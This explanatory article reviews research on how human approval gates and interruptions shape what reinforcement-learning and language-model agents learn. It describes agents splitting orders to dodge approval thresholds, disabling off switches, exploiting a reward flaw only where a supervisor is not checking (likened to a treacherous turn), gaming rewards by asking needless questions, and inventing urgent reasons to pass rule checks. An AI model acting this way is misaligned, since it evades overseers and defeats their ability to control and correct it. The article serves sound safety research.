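# How human approval steps affect what AI agents learn to pursue

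## What an approval gate is and how it can affect learning

An approval gate is a point in an automated task where a proposed action waits until a person, the approver, allows or refuses it. Designers usually place gates before consequential actions, meaning those that are hard to undo or that affect people, money, data or safety outside the task. A coding program may have to stop before it deletes files, a clinical system before it changes a drug order, and a weapon before it fires. Gates have spread quickly with AI agents, which are programs that carry out a task in many steps, such as searching, editing files and sending messages. Most agents are built on large language models. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 agent products and found that 15 ask the user for permission while the agent is working.

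Every gate adds some friction, meaning delay, effort or lost reward. Anyone under pressure to get more done has a reason to reduce that friction, and weakening the check is often the easiest way to do it. People tend to confuse the claim that the gate changes what the agent learns to pursue with the claim that it changes how people behave around the agent. Either can be true without the other, and they need different evidence.

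### One purchase, step by step

Suppose someone furnishing a small office tells a shopping agent to buy four chairs for at most £500. *Flow Examples*, from the AP2 protocol for payments by software agents, gives the sequence for a buyer who is present. The agent fills a cart and selects a means of payment, and the merchant issues a signed checkout, here for £480, which serves as the proposal. The task then pauses, because payment needs a mandate (a signed record of consent). A "trusted surface", a screen the protocol relies on to show the terms, displays the purchase. The buyer decides whether to approve it and proves their identity with a fingerprint or something similar. If the buyer approves, the signed mandate goes to the company that holds the payment credentials, which issues a one-purpose token. The merchant compares the mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Finally,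 AP2 requires that the agent receive a signed receipt whether the payment processor accepts or rejects the payment.

The buyer, as the approver, may also refuse, which is called a denial. According to the guide to the agent toolkit from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, execution stays paused until an answer arrives, indefinitely if necessary. A denial blocks the action and sends the model a message it can use to change its approach. The approver can also allow the action with changes, such as three chairs instead of the four the agent proposed. This is action modification, meaning that the action carried out differs from the one the agent chose.

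What an agent is told after a decision affects what it does next. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tested this with software guardrails in place of a human approver. One small model, Qwen3.5-2B, attempted each denied action about 1.9 times when it was told only of the denial, and 1.4 times when it was also given the reason. Across all the models, agents that were given the reason supplied what was missing and got the action through properly for only 9.1% of denied actions, compared with 5.5% without the reason.

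The display step can fail even when everything on the screen is accurate. An order for one chair at £120 looks fine by itself, and the approver may not notice that it is the fifth such order. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) calls this a cumulative authorization failure. It proposes showing the approver the combined consequence of a series of actions, drawn from a record that does not depend on the agent's account.

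Gates also differ in what prevents the agent from acting without approval. In the chair purchase, the payment can't go through without a signature, whatever the agent does. Sanko and Tian (2026), in *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, point out that other checkpoints exist only because of an instruction. An agent that is only instructed to check before paying can still pay without checking.

### Consent, exception and plain questions

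Under management by consent, the machine acts only if a person agrees, while under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects. The two differ in what happens when nobody responds. If the buyer has gone to lunch, the machine leaves the chairs in the cart under management by consent but orders them under management by exception.

Most products mix consent gates with management by exception. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends three tiers. The agent takes safe, reversible steps freely. For recoverable ones, such as sending an email, it proceeds but notifies the user and offers a chance to undo, which is close to management by exception. It waits for explicit approval before deleting data or sending money. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar approach, which sorts actions by how reversible they are and how much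 damage they could do. Fixed rules forbid some actions and allow others, and the rest go to a person. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* also lists proceeding "with safe default" as one option when the user does not respond. If that default is to act, the consent gate becomes management by exception for anyone who is slow to answer.

One AP2 mode fits neither description well. When the buyer is absent, the agent authorises the individual purchase itself, within limits the buyer signed beforehand, such as a price ceiling. The buyer has consented to a class of purchases without seeing the one that goes through. A merchant can still return an error that brings the buyer back to approve the actual terms.

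A request for permission also differs from a request for missing information, though both may reach the user as the same kind of pop-up. *SemaClaw* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) and Anthropic's toolkit each handle both kinds of request through one piece of software. An agent that asks "May I pay £480?" needs authority, while one that asks "Which address should the chairs go to?" needs a fact. This difference matters a lot for learning. An answer about the address makes the agent more likely to finish the job, but a permission request usually doesn't, because at best the agent is allowed to do what it had already proposed. Training that makes an agent better at asking questions may therefore not make it any more willing to ask permission.

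### Policy, reward and reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts in an environment and receives a numerical reward based on the outcome. Its policy is its rule for picking the next action, and training changes the policy to increase the reward. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) applies these terms to language models, treating the model as a policy that takes in the text so far and produces the next step. In a typical training run, the model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that steps from high-scoring attempts become more likely. The procedure does not require the agent to understand or desire the reward.

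In most products, the model's internal numbers stay fixed during use. If the office manager denies a purchase, the model can take the denial into account for the rest of that task, because the message is now part of the text it reads. The denial has no lasting effect on the model unless someone includes the record in later training. A gate changes a policy only when it changes the attempts, the scores or the data that training uses.

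### Four routes from a gate to a training signal

Asking can reduce an agent's reward. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) lets an agent answer a question at once or look something up first, and multiplies its reward by a discount factor *r* for each step of delay. If the agent would be right 60% of the time without the lookup and 90% of the time with it, looking up earns more reward on average only when 0.9*r* is greater than 0.6, that is, when *r* is above two thirds. The agent in that paper looks things up in documents, but the same formula would apply to a pause for a person. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) deducted 0.1 from the reward for a question that a simulated user could not answer and 0.5 for one that would take the user real work.

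An agent can also learn to ask too often if asking lowers its reward less than doing the work might. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a case in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, about the training of Cursor's coding model, Composer. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and bad edits lowered its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since code it didn't write couldn't lower its score. Cursor noticed that the rate of edits was falling and changed the reward.

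A denial can lower the task score. Many rewards pay only for a finished job. *RetroAgent* (2026), a system that plans chemical syntheses, gives up to 1.0 for a complete plan, less deductions for heavy use of its search budget, and −1.0 for an honest failure. There is no human gate in that system, but a simplified version of its reward shows what one would do to the chair purchase. Say a finished purchase earns 1, each extra turn costs 0.05 and no purchase earns −1. Orders above £200 need approval. One gated order, with a turn spent on asking, earns 0.95 after a yes and −1 after a no. Four separate orders of £120 need no approval, take three extra turns and earn 0.85 for certain. If the approver says yes with probability *q*, asking pays better only when

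0.95*q* − (1 − *q*) > 0.85,

which requires *q* to be above roughly 0.95. An approver who turns down one request in ten would, under this reward, be training the agent to split its orders. If the shop's system adds small orders together, so that splitting no longer avoids the gate, asking beats giving up at any value of *q* above zero. Much of the danger on this route lies in the way round the gate. The learning algorithm matters too, as does what it receives when a person blocks an action: Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, sent the learner a large penalty with no sign of whether a person or the environment had caused it.

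An approval can enter the training data as a positive label. In the most direct form, approval as reward, training increases the person's approval or a prediction of it. Cursor uses a less direct method, turning users' responses to Composer into reward, and can release a retrained model about every five hours. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that training on approvals becomes dangerous when approvers are tired. A quick yes then counts as success, and training favours whatever brings quick yeses, such as confident summaries or plans that are easy to skim. They argue from known weaknesses of training on human ratings and did not measure the effect at a gate. Stored decisions can also be used to train a replacement for the approver. Abel and colleagues proposed recording each block so that software could repeat it and the human could "retire".

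The gate may also be absent from training and appear only in use. The programmer Simon Willison quotes Cursor's statement that training Composer took hundreds of thousands of sandboxed coding environments running at once. No staff could answer permission prompts at that scale, and Jackson and colleagues note that simulating the computer is much easier than simulating the person who oversees it. An agent trained without a gate has its first request denied only when it is in use, and its response depends on how its training generalizes.

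*Search Engines Never Say No* (2026) describes a parallel case, a search tool that refused when a question had no answer. With the refusals, the share of such questions that three models declined to answer rose from 24.4% to 83.7%. Search-R1, whose training never rewarded answering "unknown", declined in under 1% of cases and kept giving wrong answers. Its reward may explain this, but two of Anthropic's models, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, also hardly responded to the refusals, moving from 1.4% to 3.2%, so ignoring a refusal is weak evidence about how a model was rewarded in training.

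### Who adapts

If the office approved 90% of the agent's purchases in January and 98% in June, the rise could have several causes. Retraining may have made the model better at proposing purchases the office wants, the approver may have stopped reading the requests, or the firm may have changed its rules about which purchases need approval. The approval rate, which is the share of all requests that approvers allow, would look the same in each case. The catch rate, which is the share of harmful proposals that approvers refuse, would tell these cases apart, but measuring it requires someone to know which proposals were harmful.

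Approvers can fail even when the machine does not change. In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 airline pilots fly eight descents in which the automated flight systems proposed actions for the pilots to accept. Each descent contained a conflict, either within the air traffic clearance or in how the automation carried it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and accepted the action, especially under time pressure. They were most likely to miss a conflict of the second kind when the automation did more than they expected. Olson and Sarter attribute the failures partly to poor feedback from the system, so some pilots may have examined an action and still missed the conflict, rather than rubber-stamping the action (approving it without examining it).

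Organisations adapt by changing which actions reach a person. The *Hitchhiker's Guide* advises developers to consider dropping the approval step for any type of action that users always approve. Wang and colleagues observe that "always allow" clicks only widen an agent's permissions, since products have no systematic way of narrowing them. Several coding agents now let a second language model decide in the user's place. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested three such checkers and found that they wrongly approved between 54% and 93% of actions outside what the user had asked for. Nobody had written down a prohibition against most of those actions, so the checkers had to infer the limits. Files from outside an organisation can also loosen its rules. Sanko and Tian studied 1.53 million shared "skills", instruction files that agents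 load for particular jobs, and estimate that about one in seventeen contains a line reducing human oversight, such as an order to proceed without confirmation.

### What "learning to want" can mean

Saying that an agent has learned to want something can mean that training gave it a disposition that persists when the situation changes, with no claim about feelings. An agent that asks before paying because its instructions say so is obeying. Training also produces obedience, but what an obedient agent does depends on whoever writes the instructions, and its behavior can reverse if the instructions do. An agent with a learned aim might want the buyer's consent, or it might want to finish purchases with as little friction as possible. When the approval gate works and asking takes little time or effort, all of these agents stop and ask. Three changes to the situation help to tell them apart.

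| Change | Agent obeying an instruction to ask | Agent that treats asking as a cost | Agent that aims to have consent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the gate and the instruction | Pays without asking | Pays without asking | Looks for another way to ask |
| Raise the price of asking | Keeps asking | Asks less | Keeps asking, unless the price is extreme |
| Bring in a more lenient approver | Asks as before | Asks more, since fewer requests fail | Asks as before |

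Removing the gate is the easiest of these tests to run and to misread. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (2026), agents had to check the free disk space on a server. All of them stopped when the server displayed a notice denying access to agents, and all of them finished the job when there was no notice. The most capable model went ahead despite the notice when it was told in its instructions that the owner had authorised the check. Stopping evidently depended on the signal. But reading disk space is harmless, so even an agent that firmly aimed to act only with consent would have had little reason to hesitate once the notice was gone. The test needs an action that plainly calls for consent even without a gate.

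Changing a penalty only in the reward formula does not affect a policy that has already been trained. The experimenter has to state the new penalty in the task, as *Calibrate-Then-Act* does with its discount factor, or train several agents with different penalties and compare them. The first method measures how an agent weighs a penalty it can see, while the second measures how a penalty during training has shaped the agent's behavior.

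Testing an agent with a different approver shows whether it has learned what one particular person approves. Sun and colleagues trained their agent with one simulated user, played by the model GPT-5-Nano, and then tested it with four others. Its task score stayed between 54.7 and 58.1, but the share of sessions in which it made only easy demands of the user varied more, from 74.9% to 89.5%. Since the simulated user also judged how demanding each question was, this variation may come from differences in grading as much as from differences in the agent's behaviour. A cleaner test would change the approver but keep the same grader.

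## Theory: what learning algorithms do when a person can block an action

Tests like these examine an agent after training. Mathematical work on reinforcement learning covers what happens when a person repeatedly stops an agent that is still learning. What the agent learns depends heavily on the algorithm. Some algorithms learn the same policy they would have learned without interventions, while others learn a policy that avoids the person or behaves well only where the person checks.

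### Interrupting a robot while it learns

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can sort boxes indoors for a reward of 0.6 or go outside and carry boxes in for a reward of 1. Carrying has the higher reward because the owner prefers that task. But it rains half the time, and when it rains a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the trip earns nothing. Going outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and a robot that learns from these results will stay indoors and sort, which is not what the owner wanted.

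A learner can also come to avoid states where people can interrupt it. One of the paper's proofs uses a task in which rewards lose half their value with each step of delay. Repeating one action gives a reward of 0.9 per step, for a total discounted reward of 1.8. Repeating another gives 1 per step, for a total of 2, but leads through a state where an interruption forces a move that gives no reward. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, the total for this second route falls below 1.75. The best policy that takes interruptions into account therefore never enters that state, so people never have a chance to interrupt it.

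Orseau and Armstrong's remedy is to model an interruption as a forced change in the agent's own behaviour, so that it is no longer part of the task. In a situation *h*, the agent acts according to the mixture

θ*I*(*h*) × (forced policy) + (1 − θ*I*(*h*)) × (its own policy),

where *I*(*h*) is the chance that the situation calls for an interruption and θ is the chance that the call takes effect. They call a policy safely interruptible if learning under interruptions still leads, in the long run, to choices that would be optimal if the interruptions stopped.

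Whether an algorithm meets this standard can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both keep a table of estimates *Q*(*s*, *a*), the total reward to expect after taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step, they move the estimate towards the reward just received plus the estimated value of the next action. Q-learning uses the best available next action, even if the agent didn't take it, while Sarsa uses the action that actually followed. Leaving aside discounting and everything after the first trip, Q-learning values going outside at 1, because the best thing to do there is to carry a box. Sarsa values it at 0.5, because half the time a shutdown followed. Sorting is worth 0.6, so the Q-learning robot keeps going out and the Sarsa robot stays in. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa is not. They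 also showed that Sarsa becomes safely interruptible if its update uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy instead of the forced one.

These proofs have conditions that a real approval gate may not meet. They cover finite tasks in which the agent never stops trying every action in every state, so θ has to start below 1 and rise slowly. Under one schedule that satisfies the proof, a press of the stop button fails with probability *c*/log *t* at step *t*. With *c* set to 1, about 7% of presses would still fail after a million steps. A smaller constant reduces the failures, but a button that always worked from the start could prevent the agent from ever finding out where the interrupted actions lead. Orseau and Armstrong also assume that the reward is correct, and they leave open whether policy-search methods, which adjust the policy directly, can easily be made safely interruptible.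 Most reinforcement learning on language models uses such methods.

### When the executed action is not the chosen one

An approver may judge the particular proposal, or the agent's conduct as a whole, before letting anything through. Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, built a model general enough for both. The usual model in reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, consists of states *S*, actions *A*, a rule *P*ₛ for how actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function *R* and a discount factor γ. Their modified-action Markov decision process (MAMDP) adds one item:

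(*S*, *A*, *P*ₛ, *P*ₐ, *R*, γ), where *P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*) = Pr(the executed action is *a*, given policy π and state *s*).

If nobody intervenes, *P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*) is π(*a* | *s*), the probability that the agent picks *a*. With an approval gate that allows action *a* with probability *q*, *P*ₐ(*a* | π, *s*) = *q* × π(*a* | *s*), and the agent does nothing when the approver refuses. For example, if an agent proposes a £480 order 80% of the time and the approver allows half of such orders, the agent places the order 40% of the time. Because *P*ₐ takes the whole policy as an input, the model also covers a supervisor who checks how the agent would act in other states before allowing it to continue.

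Langlois and Everitt describe two ways training can favour getting round such a supervisor. An algorithm has an adversarial state incentive if it prefers policies that steer towards situations with less oversight, for example by hiding or disabling an off switch in advance. It has an adversarial policy incentive if it prefers policies that get past the supervisor in the current situation, by choosing actions that do not trigger a block or by looking harmless under inspection. Moving the office's shopping to a supplier account that needs no approval would fit the state incentive. Splitting the chair order would fit the policy incentive, as would the behaviour of an Atari-playing agent that learned to fool the software trained to block it.

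Langlois and Everitt derive these incentives from influence diagrams, which are graphs of what affects what in a decision problem. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) show that two reasonable readings of the same diagram can lead to opposite conclusions about what a system has reason to influence. They consider the method reliable only if the agent's decisions are the only part of the system that adapts. Human approvers also adapt. For example, an approver who reads requests less carefully as the agent's record improves changes *P*ₐ during training, whereas the model holds it fixed. This objection does not affect the results about which algorithms respond to blocking, because those follow from the equations that each algorithm solves.

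### Four objectives, two of which ignore the supervisor

The common objectives in reinforcement learning all lead to the same optimal policy in an ordinary decision process, but they lead to different policies once someone can change the agent's actions.

Reward maximisation is the most direct approach. The algorithm tries out whole policies, adds up the reward each one collects with the supervisor in place, and keeps the better ones. Evolution strategies do this with random variations of a policy. Because the total reward already reflects every blocked action, the algorithm selects for any behaviour that raises that total, including evading the supervisor.

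Q-learning pursues a different objective, called Bellman optimality:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *R*(*s*, *a*) + γ × E[max over *a*′ of *Q*(*s*′, *a*′)],

where *s*′ is the next state, *a*′ is a possible action there and E stands for the average over possible next states. *P*ₐ appears nowhere in this equation. Each entry in the table describes what follows once an action has gone through, and the maximum picks the best next action as though nobody could block it. The result is the optimal policy for a world without the supervisor, even though all the training took place under supervision.

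Sarsa-type algorithms replace the maximum with the value of a particular next action, and Langlois and Everitt noticed two ways to choose that action. One, the virtual policy value objective, draws it from the agent's own policy, π. *P*ₐ drops out again, so the agent ignores blocking, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa therefore ignores the supervisor even though it learns "on-policy", meaning about the policy it is following, which contradicted an earlier suggestion that on-policy learning determines how an algorithm responds to blocking.

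The empirical policy value objective uses the action that was actually executed, drawn from *P*ₐ. Expected blocks now lower the value of any action that leads towards them, so the agent has a reason to avoid them. At the current step, though, the estimate is still for an action that has been executed, so the agent ignores the chance that its present choice will be blocked. It therefore has the state incentive but not the policy incentive. This objective may also have no solution. In one three-action task, the supervisor replaces the third action only if the agent always picks it. The third action has the highest value when the agent picks it with probability below 1, but at probability 1 its value falls to −0.8, below the first action's value of 2, so no policy is stable.

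### A supervisor who checks a simulation

Langlois and Everitt tested these predictions in a small task called Simulation-Oversight. The agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other one. It can then complete the job honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Completing the job honestly earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earns 1 in simulation and 3 in reality. Whenever the agent ends up in reality, a supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort, which gives a reward of −3.

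An honest agent that chooses reality and always completes the job averages 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 0 = 1.8.

With no supervisor, the best policy would be to choose reality and exploit everywhere, which would earn an average of 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 1 = 2.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa should learn this policy. With the supervisor, this policy leads to an abort on every visit to reality and earns an average of 0.9 × (−3) + 0.1 × 1 = −2.6.

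Empirical Sarsa should learn that reality ends in an abort and choose the simulation. It should keep exploiting, since its table cannot link an exploit in the simulation to an abort in reality. That gives 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−3) = 0.6.

A true reward maximiser should choose reality, then exploit if it ends up in reality and complete the job if it ends up in the simulation, where the supervisor looks. Its expected reward is 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 0 = 2.7.

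The training runs matched all four predictions. Each algorithm produced the same policy in all 100 independent runs, choosing the actions below with probability above 99%.

| Learner | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
| Virtual Sarsa | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | −2.6 |
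| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits | Tries to exploit, aborted | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Completes | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Reality | Completes | Completes | 1.8 |

The three table-based learners started with the honest policy because of how the program happened to break ties, then moved to policies that earned less. Langlois and Everitt take this as evidence against the common assumption that reinforcement learning always produces reward-maximising behaviour. They also argue that the lowest-scoring learners may be the most desirable here, because an agent that openly tries to exploit the flaw shows the supervisor that the reward is wrong. The evolution strategy learned a policy that hides the flaw, though it needed far more training data to do so. They compare this policy to a "treacherous turn", in which a system cooperates until it has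 an opportunity to do otherwise. The algorithm contains no representation of a supervisor or an intention to deceive, and it reached this policy simply by keeping the policies that scored higher.

The deception works only if the agent can tell the simulation from reality. If the two looked identical, the agent would have to act the same way in both. Completing everywhere would still earn 1.8, and exploiting everywhere would earn −2.6 or 0.6, so even a perfect reward maximiser would do the honest job. Honesty also depends on the supervisor acting on what the test reveals. If the two look identical but the supervisor aborts only a share *c* of the exploits in reality, choosing reality and exploiting earns 2.8 − 5.4*c*, which beats honesty when *c* is below about 19%.

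### The off switch and the whisky

Two further experiments used small grids in which the agent walks to a goal. In one, a supervisor has a 50% chance of permanently stopping the agent when it crosses a certain square, unless the agent has already pressed a button that disables the off switch. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy pressed the button, while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa did not.

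In the other grid, a bottle of whisky stands on the direct route. Drinking it earns a small reward, but afterwards each of the agent's actions has a 90% chance of being replaced by a random one, usually a step away from the goal. The ranking was reversed in this grid, with Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoiding the whisky while Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it.

The off switch and the whisky affect the algorithm in the same way, by making the executed action differ from the chosen one. An algorithm that ignores this difference will leave its off switch alone, but it will also ignore damage to itself. These results are somewhat weaker than those from Simulation-Oversight. Langlois and Everitt report 10 runs in one place and 15 in another, and individual Virtual Sarsa runs in the off-switch task alternated between strategies during training.

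### What goes into the training record

An algorithm can get both grids right if the designer decides, case by case, what goes into the learner's training record. Q-learning ignores the whisky because the record lists the random action the agent performed. If the record instead listed the action the agent had chosen, Q-learning would treat the whisky as a part of the world that makes good choices turn out badly, and would learn to avoid it.

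The same change would make Q-learning respond to an approval gate. In the chair purchase, asking earned 0.95 after a yes and −1 after a no, while splitting the order always earned 0.85. Suppose that the approver allows half of the large orders. If the record lists executed actions, it shows each denial as "bought nothing". The estimate for the large order then comes only from orders that went through, so it stays at 0.95 and the agent keeps asking. If the record lists proposals, the estimate includes the denials and falls to 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 = −0.025, so the agent splits the order. The algorithm, the approver and the rewards are identical in the two cases. The penalty that Abel and colleagues attached to each block has the same effect as a record of proposals.

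If the approver refuses every large order, a record of executed actions never contains one, and the estimated value of such an order stays where it started. The theorems then no longer apply, because they require each action to be executed repeatedly. Langlois and Everitt also note that a designer can treat oversight as part of the environment only if the block depends on what the policy would do in the current state, which rules out a supervisor who checks a simulation.

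A bigger difficulty is that most developers want an agent to learn something from a denial. If the office manager refuses to buy from an unreliable supplier, the agent should propose a different supplier next time. A learner that ignores blocking never learns this. One older proposal, which Orseau and Armstrong discuss, would give the agent extra reward to compensate for each interruption. A reward of 0.95 after a denial as well as after an approval would remove any reason to split the order, but a terrible proposal would then earn as much as a good one. Deleting the denied attempts from the training data does not solve the problem either, and Orseau and Armstrong warn that it is likely to introduce its own bias. For instance, the remaining orders from the unreliable supplier would be the ones the manager found acceptable, so the supplier would look better than it is.

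A related problem arises with safety filters for robots, which replace each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) analyses "action aliasing", in which many unsafe actions lead to the same safe replacement and so earn the same reward. If the office manager cut every order above three chairs to three, orders for four chairs and for forty would earn the same reward, and the agent would have no reason to ask for less. In a simulated flight task, the filter kept the aircraft safe, but the agent learned to choose actions that would have been unsafe without it.

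The usual fix is a penalty proportional to the square of the correction. With a weight *w*, the penalty would be *w* for the order of four chairs and 1,369*w* for the order of forty. Markgraf and colleagues show that such a penalty trains the policy to avoid actions that trigger the filter. In their setting the filter is exact, so the policy can avoid the penalty only by acting safely. Human approvers make mistakes, so penalizing their corrections would also favor unsafe proposals that the approver misses.

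### How far this carries over to language models

Two features of today's language-model agents suggest that their training would respond to a gate. One is that a denial reaches the agent as text. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of safety checks for agents that operate a computer, a guard model reviews each action before it runs. If the guard blocks an action, the agent receives a short explanation and proposes another from the same screen. If the agent runs out of attempts, the task counts as a failure. *OSGuard* has no human approver, but permission prompts in coding agents also return the denial as text. In the theory's terms, the agent's own choice stays in the record and the gate is part of the environment.

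The other feature is the learning algorithm, which changes the probability of the agent's proposal whether or not anyone allowed it. Markgraf and colleagues proved that, for a common group of policy-gradient algorithms, treating the filter as part of the environment or as part of the policy gives identical updates at every step. Both versions adjust the probability of the agent's original choice using the reward received after the filter acted. This is close to reward maximisation, the objective with both adversarial incentives.

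If denials lower the score and the model sometimes gets around the gate, training should therefore make it do so more often. This is an inference from small tasks. Markgraf and colleagues' proof does not cover popular variants such as PPO, an algorithm often used on language models, and their experiments involve control problems such as flying a quadrotor. Policy-gradient training also makes small local adjustments, so it cannot reinforce an evasion the model never tries.

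An experiment by Langlois and Everitt shows that it is risky to guess how an algorithm will respond to a supervisor who overrides its actions. They gave several algorithms a choice of three actions worth 1, 0 and −1, with a supervisor who tended to execute whichever action the agent was least likely to choose. The evolution strategy learned to put most of its probability on the worst action and earned 0.55. Q-learning and both forms of Sarsa always picked the best action and earned −0.46. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, split its choices almost evenly between the best action and the middle one and earned −0.54, the lowest result. Langlois and Everitt left the explanation to later work. A likely explanation is that REINFORCE's formula is valid only for actions drawn from the agent's own policy, and here the supervisor chose the actions.

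Some checks on language models change the action directly. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) enforces company rules on an agent in two ways. A "prompt shield" returns a text notice of the block with some advice. A "token shield" also rules out the words of a forbidden call as the model writes, and makes the words of a useful call more likely. The transcript then shows a permitted call, as if the model had chosen it. *LEANGUARD* includes a repair step that searches for a permitted call close to the one the agent proposed, without consulting the model. If developers trained on such transcripts, they would reward actions that the model did not fully choose, and the result could depend on how the actions are recorded, as it does for Q-learning.

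An agent can also be blocked without being able to tell. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting payments to get around it. In one version forbidden transfers go through, and in the other the software stops them, but the agent sees the same messages in both. The agent therefore can't respond to the blocking within a task. Blocking could still affect what it learns in training if the reward depended on where the money ended up.

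These systems act on models that have already been trained, so they show how a denial reaches an agent but not what repeated denials would teach it. Behaviour that looks like an adversarial policy incentive can appear even when training included no gate. Anand and colleagues report that agents booking business trips often invented an "urgent reason" and then tried to book business class, which the rules allow only in urgent cases. Trying to finish the task could explain this as well as practice at getting past a check could.

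Nath, Graff and Krishnaswamy (2025) make the closest attempt to apply the MAMDP to language models in *Collaborate, Deliberate, Evaluate*. They prove that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse responses, has the same limitation as Q-learning. The policy it produces is optimal only if nobody modifies its actions. To test the consequences, they had small language models advise groups of simulated people on a logic puzzle. In one condition, the group members had instructions to acknowledge the advice but not act on it.

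With the DPO-trained adviser, the groups' partial-credit score fell from 83.1% to 79.4% when they disregarded the advice, but the share of fully correct solutions rose slightly, from 41.8% to 42.8%. An adviser trained with a method designed for group discussion did better on both measures in both conditions. Nath and colleagues see these results as support for the theory, though the rise in correct solutions under DPO is hard to reconcile with it. The simulated group members also scored the advice used in training, so the way they reinterpreted advice may have influenced the DPO model after all. A colleague who ignores advice also differs from an approver, who can stop an action.

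A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks with the same approver. One copy would receive each denial as a message, and its training record would keep the denied proposal. For the other copy, software would replace each denied action, and the record would show only the replacement. If the theory applies here, the first copy should learn to split its orders, while the second should keep requesting approval.

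## Theory: when asking a person is worth it to the agent

A learner of the kind just described adjusts after someone blocks it. An agent that plans ahead must first decide whether to submit its proposal to a person. A small body of game theory examines when asking serves the agent's own goal. The answer depends on how well the approver judges, what the agent loses by asking, and whether the agent's reward accounts for the harm the approver is there to prevent.

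### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the choice to one robot, one person and one proposed action. The action has some value *U* to the person, which may be positive or negative. The person knows *U* but cannot write it down for the robot. The robot aims to get the person as much value as possible, but it has only a probability distribution over *U*.

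The robot moves first. It can act at once, which yields *U*, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also announce the action and wait, in which case the person either lets it go ahead, for *U*, or switches it off, for 0. What the robot gains by waiting, compared with its best alternative, is

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0),

where π(*U*) is the probability that the person allows an action of value *U*, and E is the average over the robot's beliefs. If the person allows exactly those actions that are worth 0 or more, Δ is never negative. It is above zero whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. A robot in this position has no reason to disable its off switch, because the person will use it only when the action would have done harm.

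Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, retells an example from Stuart Russell, one of the game's inventors. Rob, a software assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking it without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice has a 60% chance of saying yes, and the bookings she approves are worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. Asking gains 8 because it avoids a 40% chance of a booking worth −20 on average. If Rob is more confident and puts the value between −10 and 90, booking is worth 40 and asking is worth 40.5, a gain of only 0.5.

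For asking to be worth it, the person's answer must also depend on the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare a switch-off unrelated to the action's value to a lightning strike, and show that the robot never does better by waiting for such a switch-off than by making its own best choice. If the approver instead says yes to everything, asking gives the same result as acting, minus any delay or other loss from asking.

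The result closely resembles a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which says that free information never leaves a decision-maker worse off on average. Neth points out that the theorem covers only agents that maximise expected value and are certain they will update their beliefs correctly. An agent that gives extra weight to the worst case may rationally turn down free information, since the information could mislead it. Some developers might want such caution, but it would weaken the agent's reason to ask a person.

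### Approvers who make mistakes

A small error rate can reverse the result. Neth considers a noisy channel on which Rob sometimes hears "yes" as "no" and "no" as "yes". With the confident Rob's numbers, and a probability *g* of mishearing, asking is worth 40.5 − 41*g*. Rob should stop asking once he mishears more than about 1.2% of answers.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. For a robot whose beliefs about *U* follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², they prove that

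Δ = σ² × E[π′(*U*)] − |μ| × Pr(*C*).

Here π′(*U*) measures how steeply the chance of approval rises with the action's value, and Pr(*C*) is the probability that the person overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with the person's ability to tell good actions from bad. The second term is the loss the robot would expect if the person overruled it at random. A designer could therefore make the robot ask more by making it less certain. But Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that uncertainty beyond what the evidence justifies lowers the value the robot delivers, and lowers it more when the robot has many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the compatible result that a robot with no uncertainty will disable its switch when the person is imperfectly rational.

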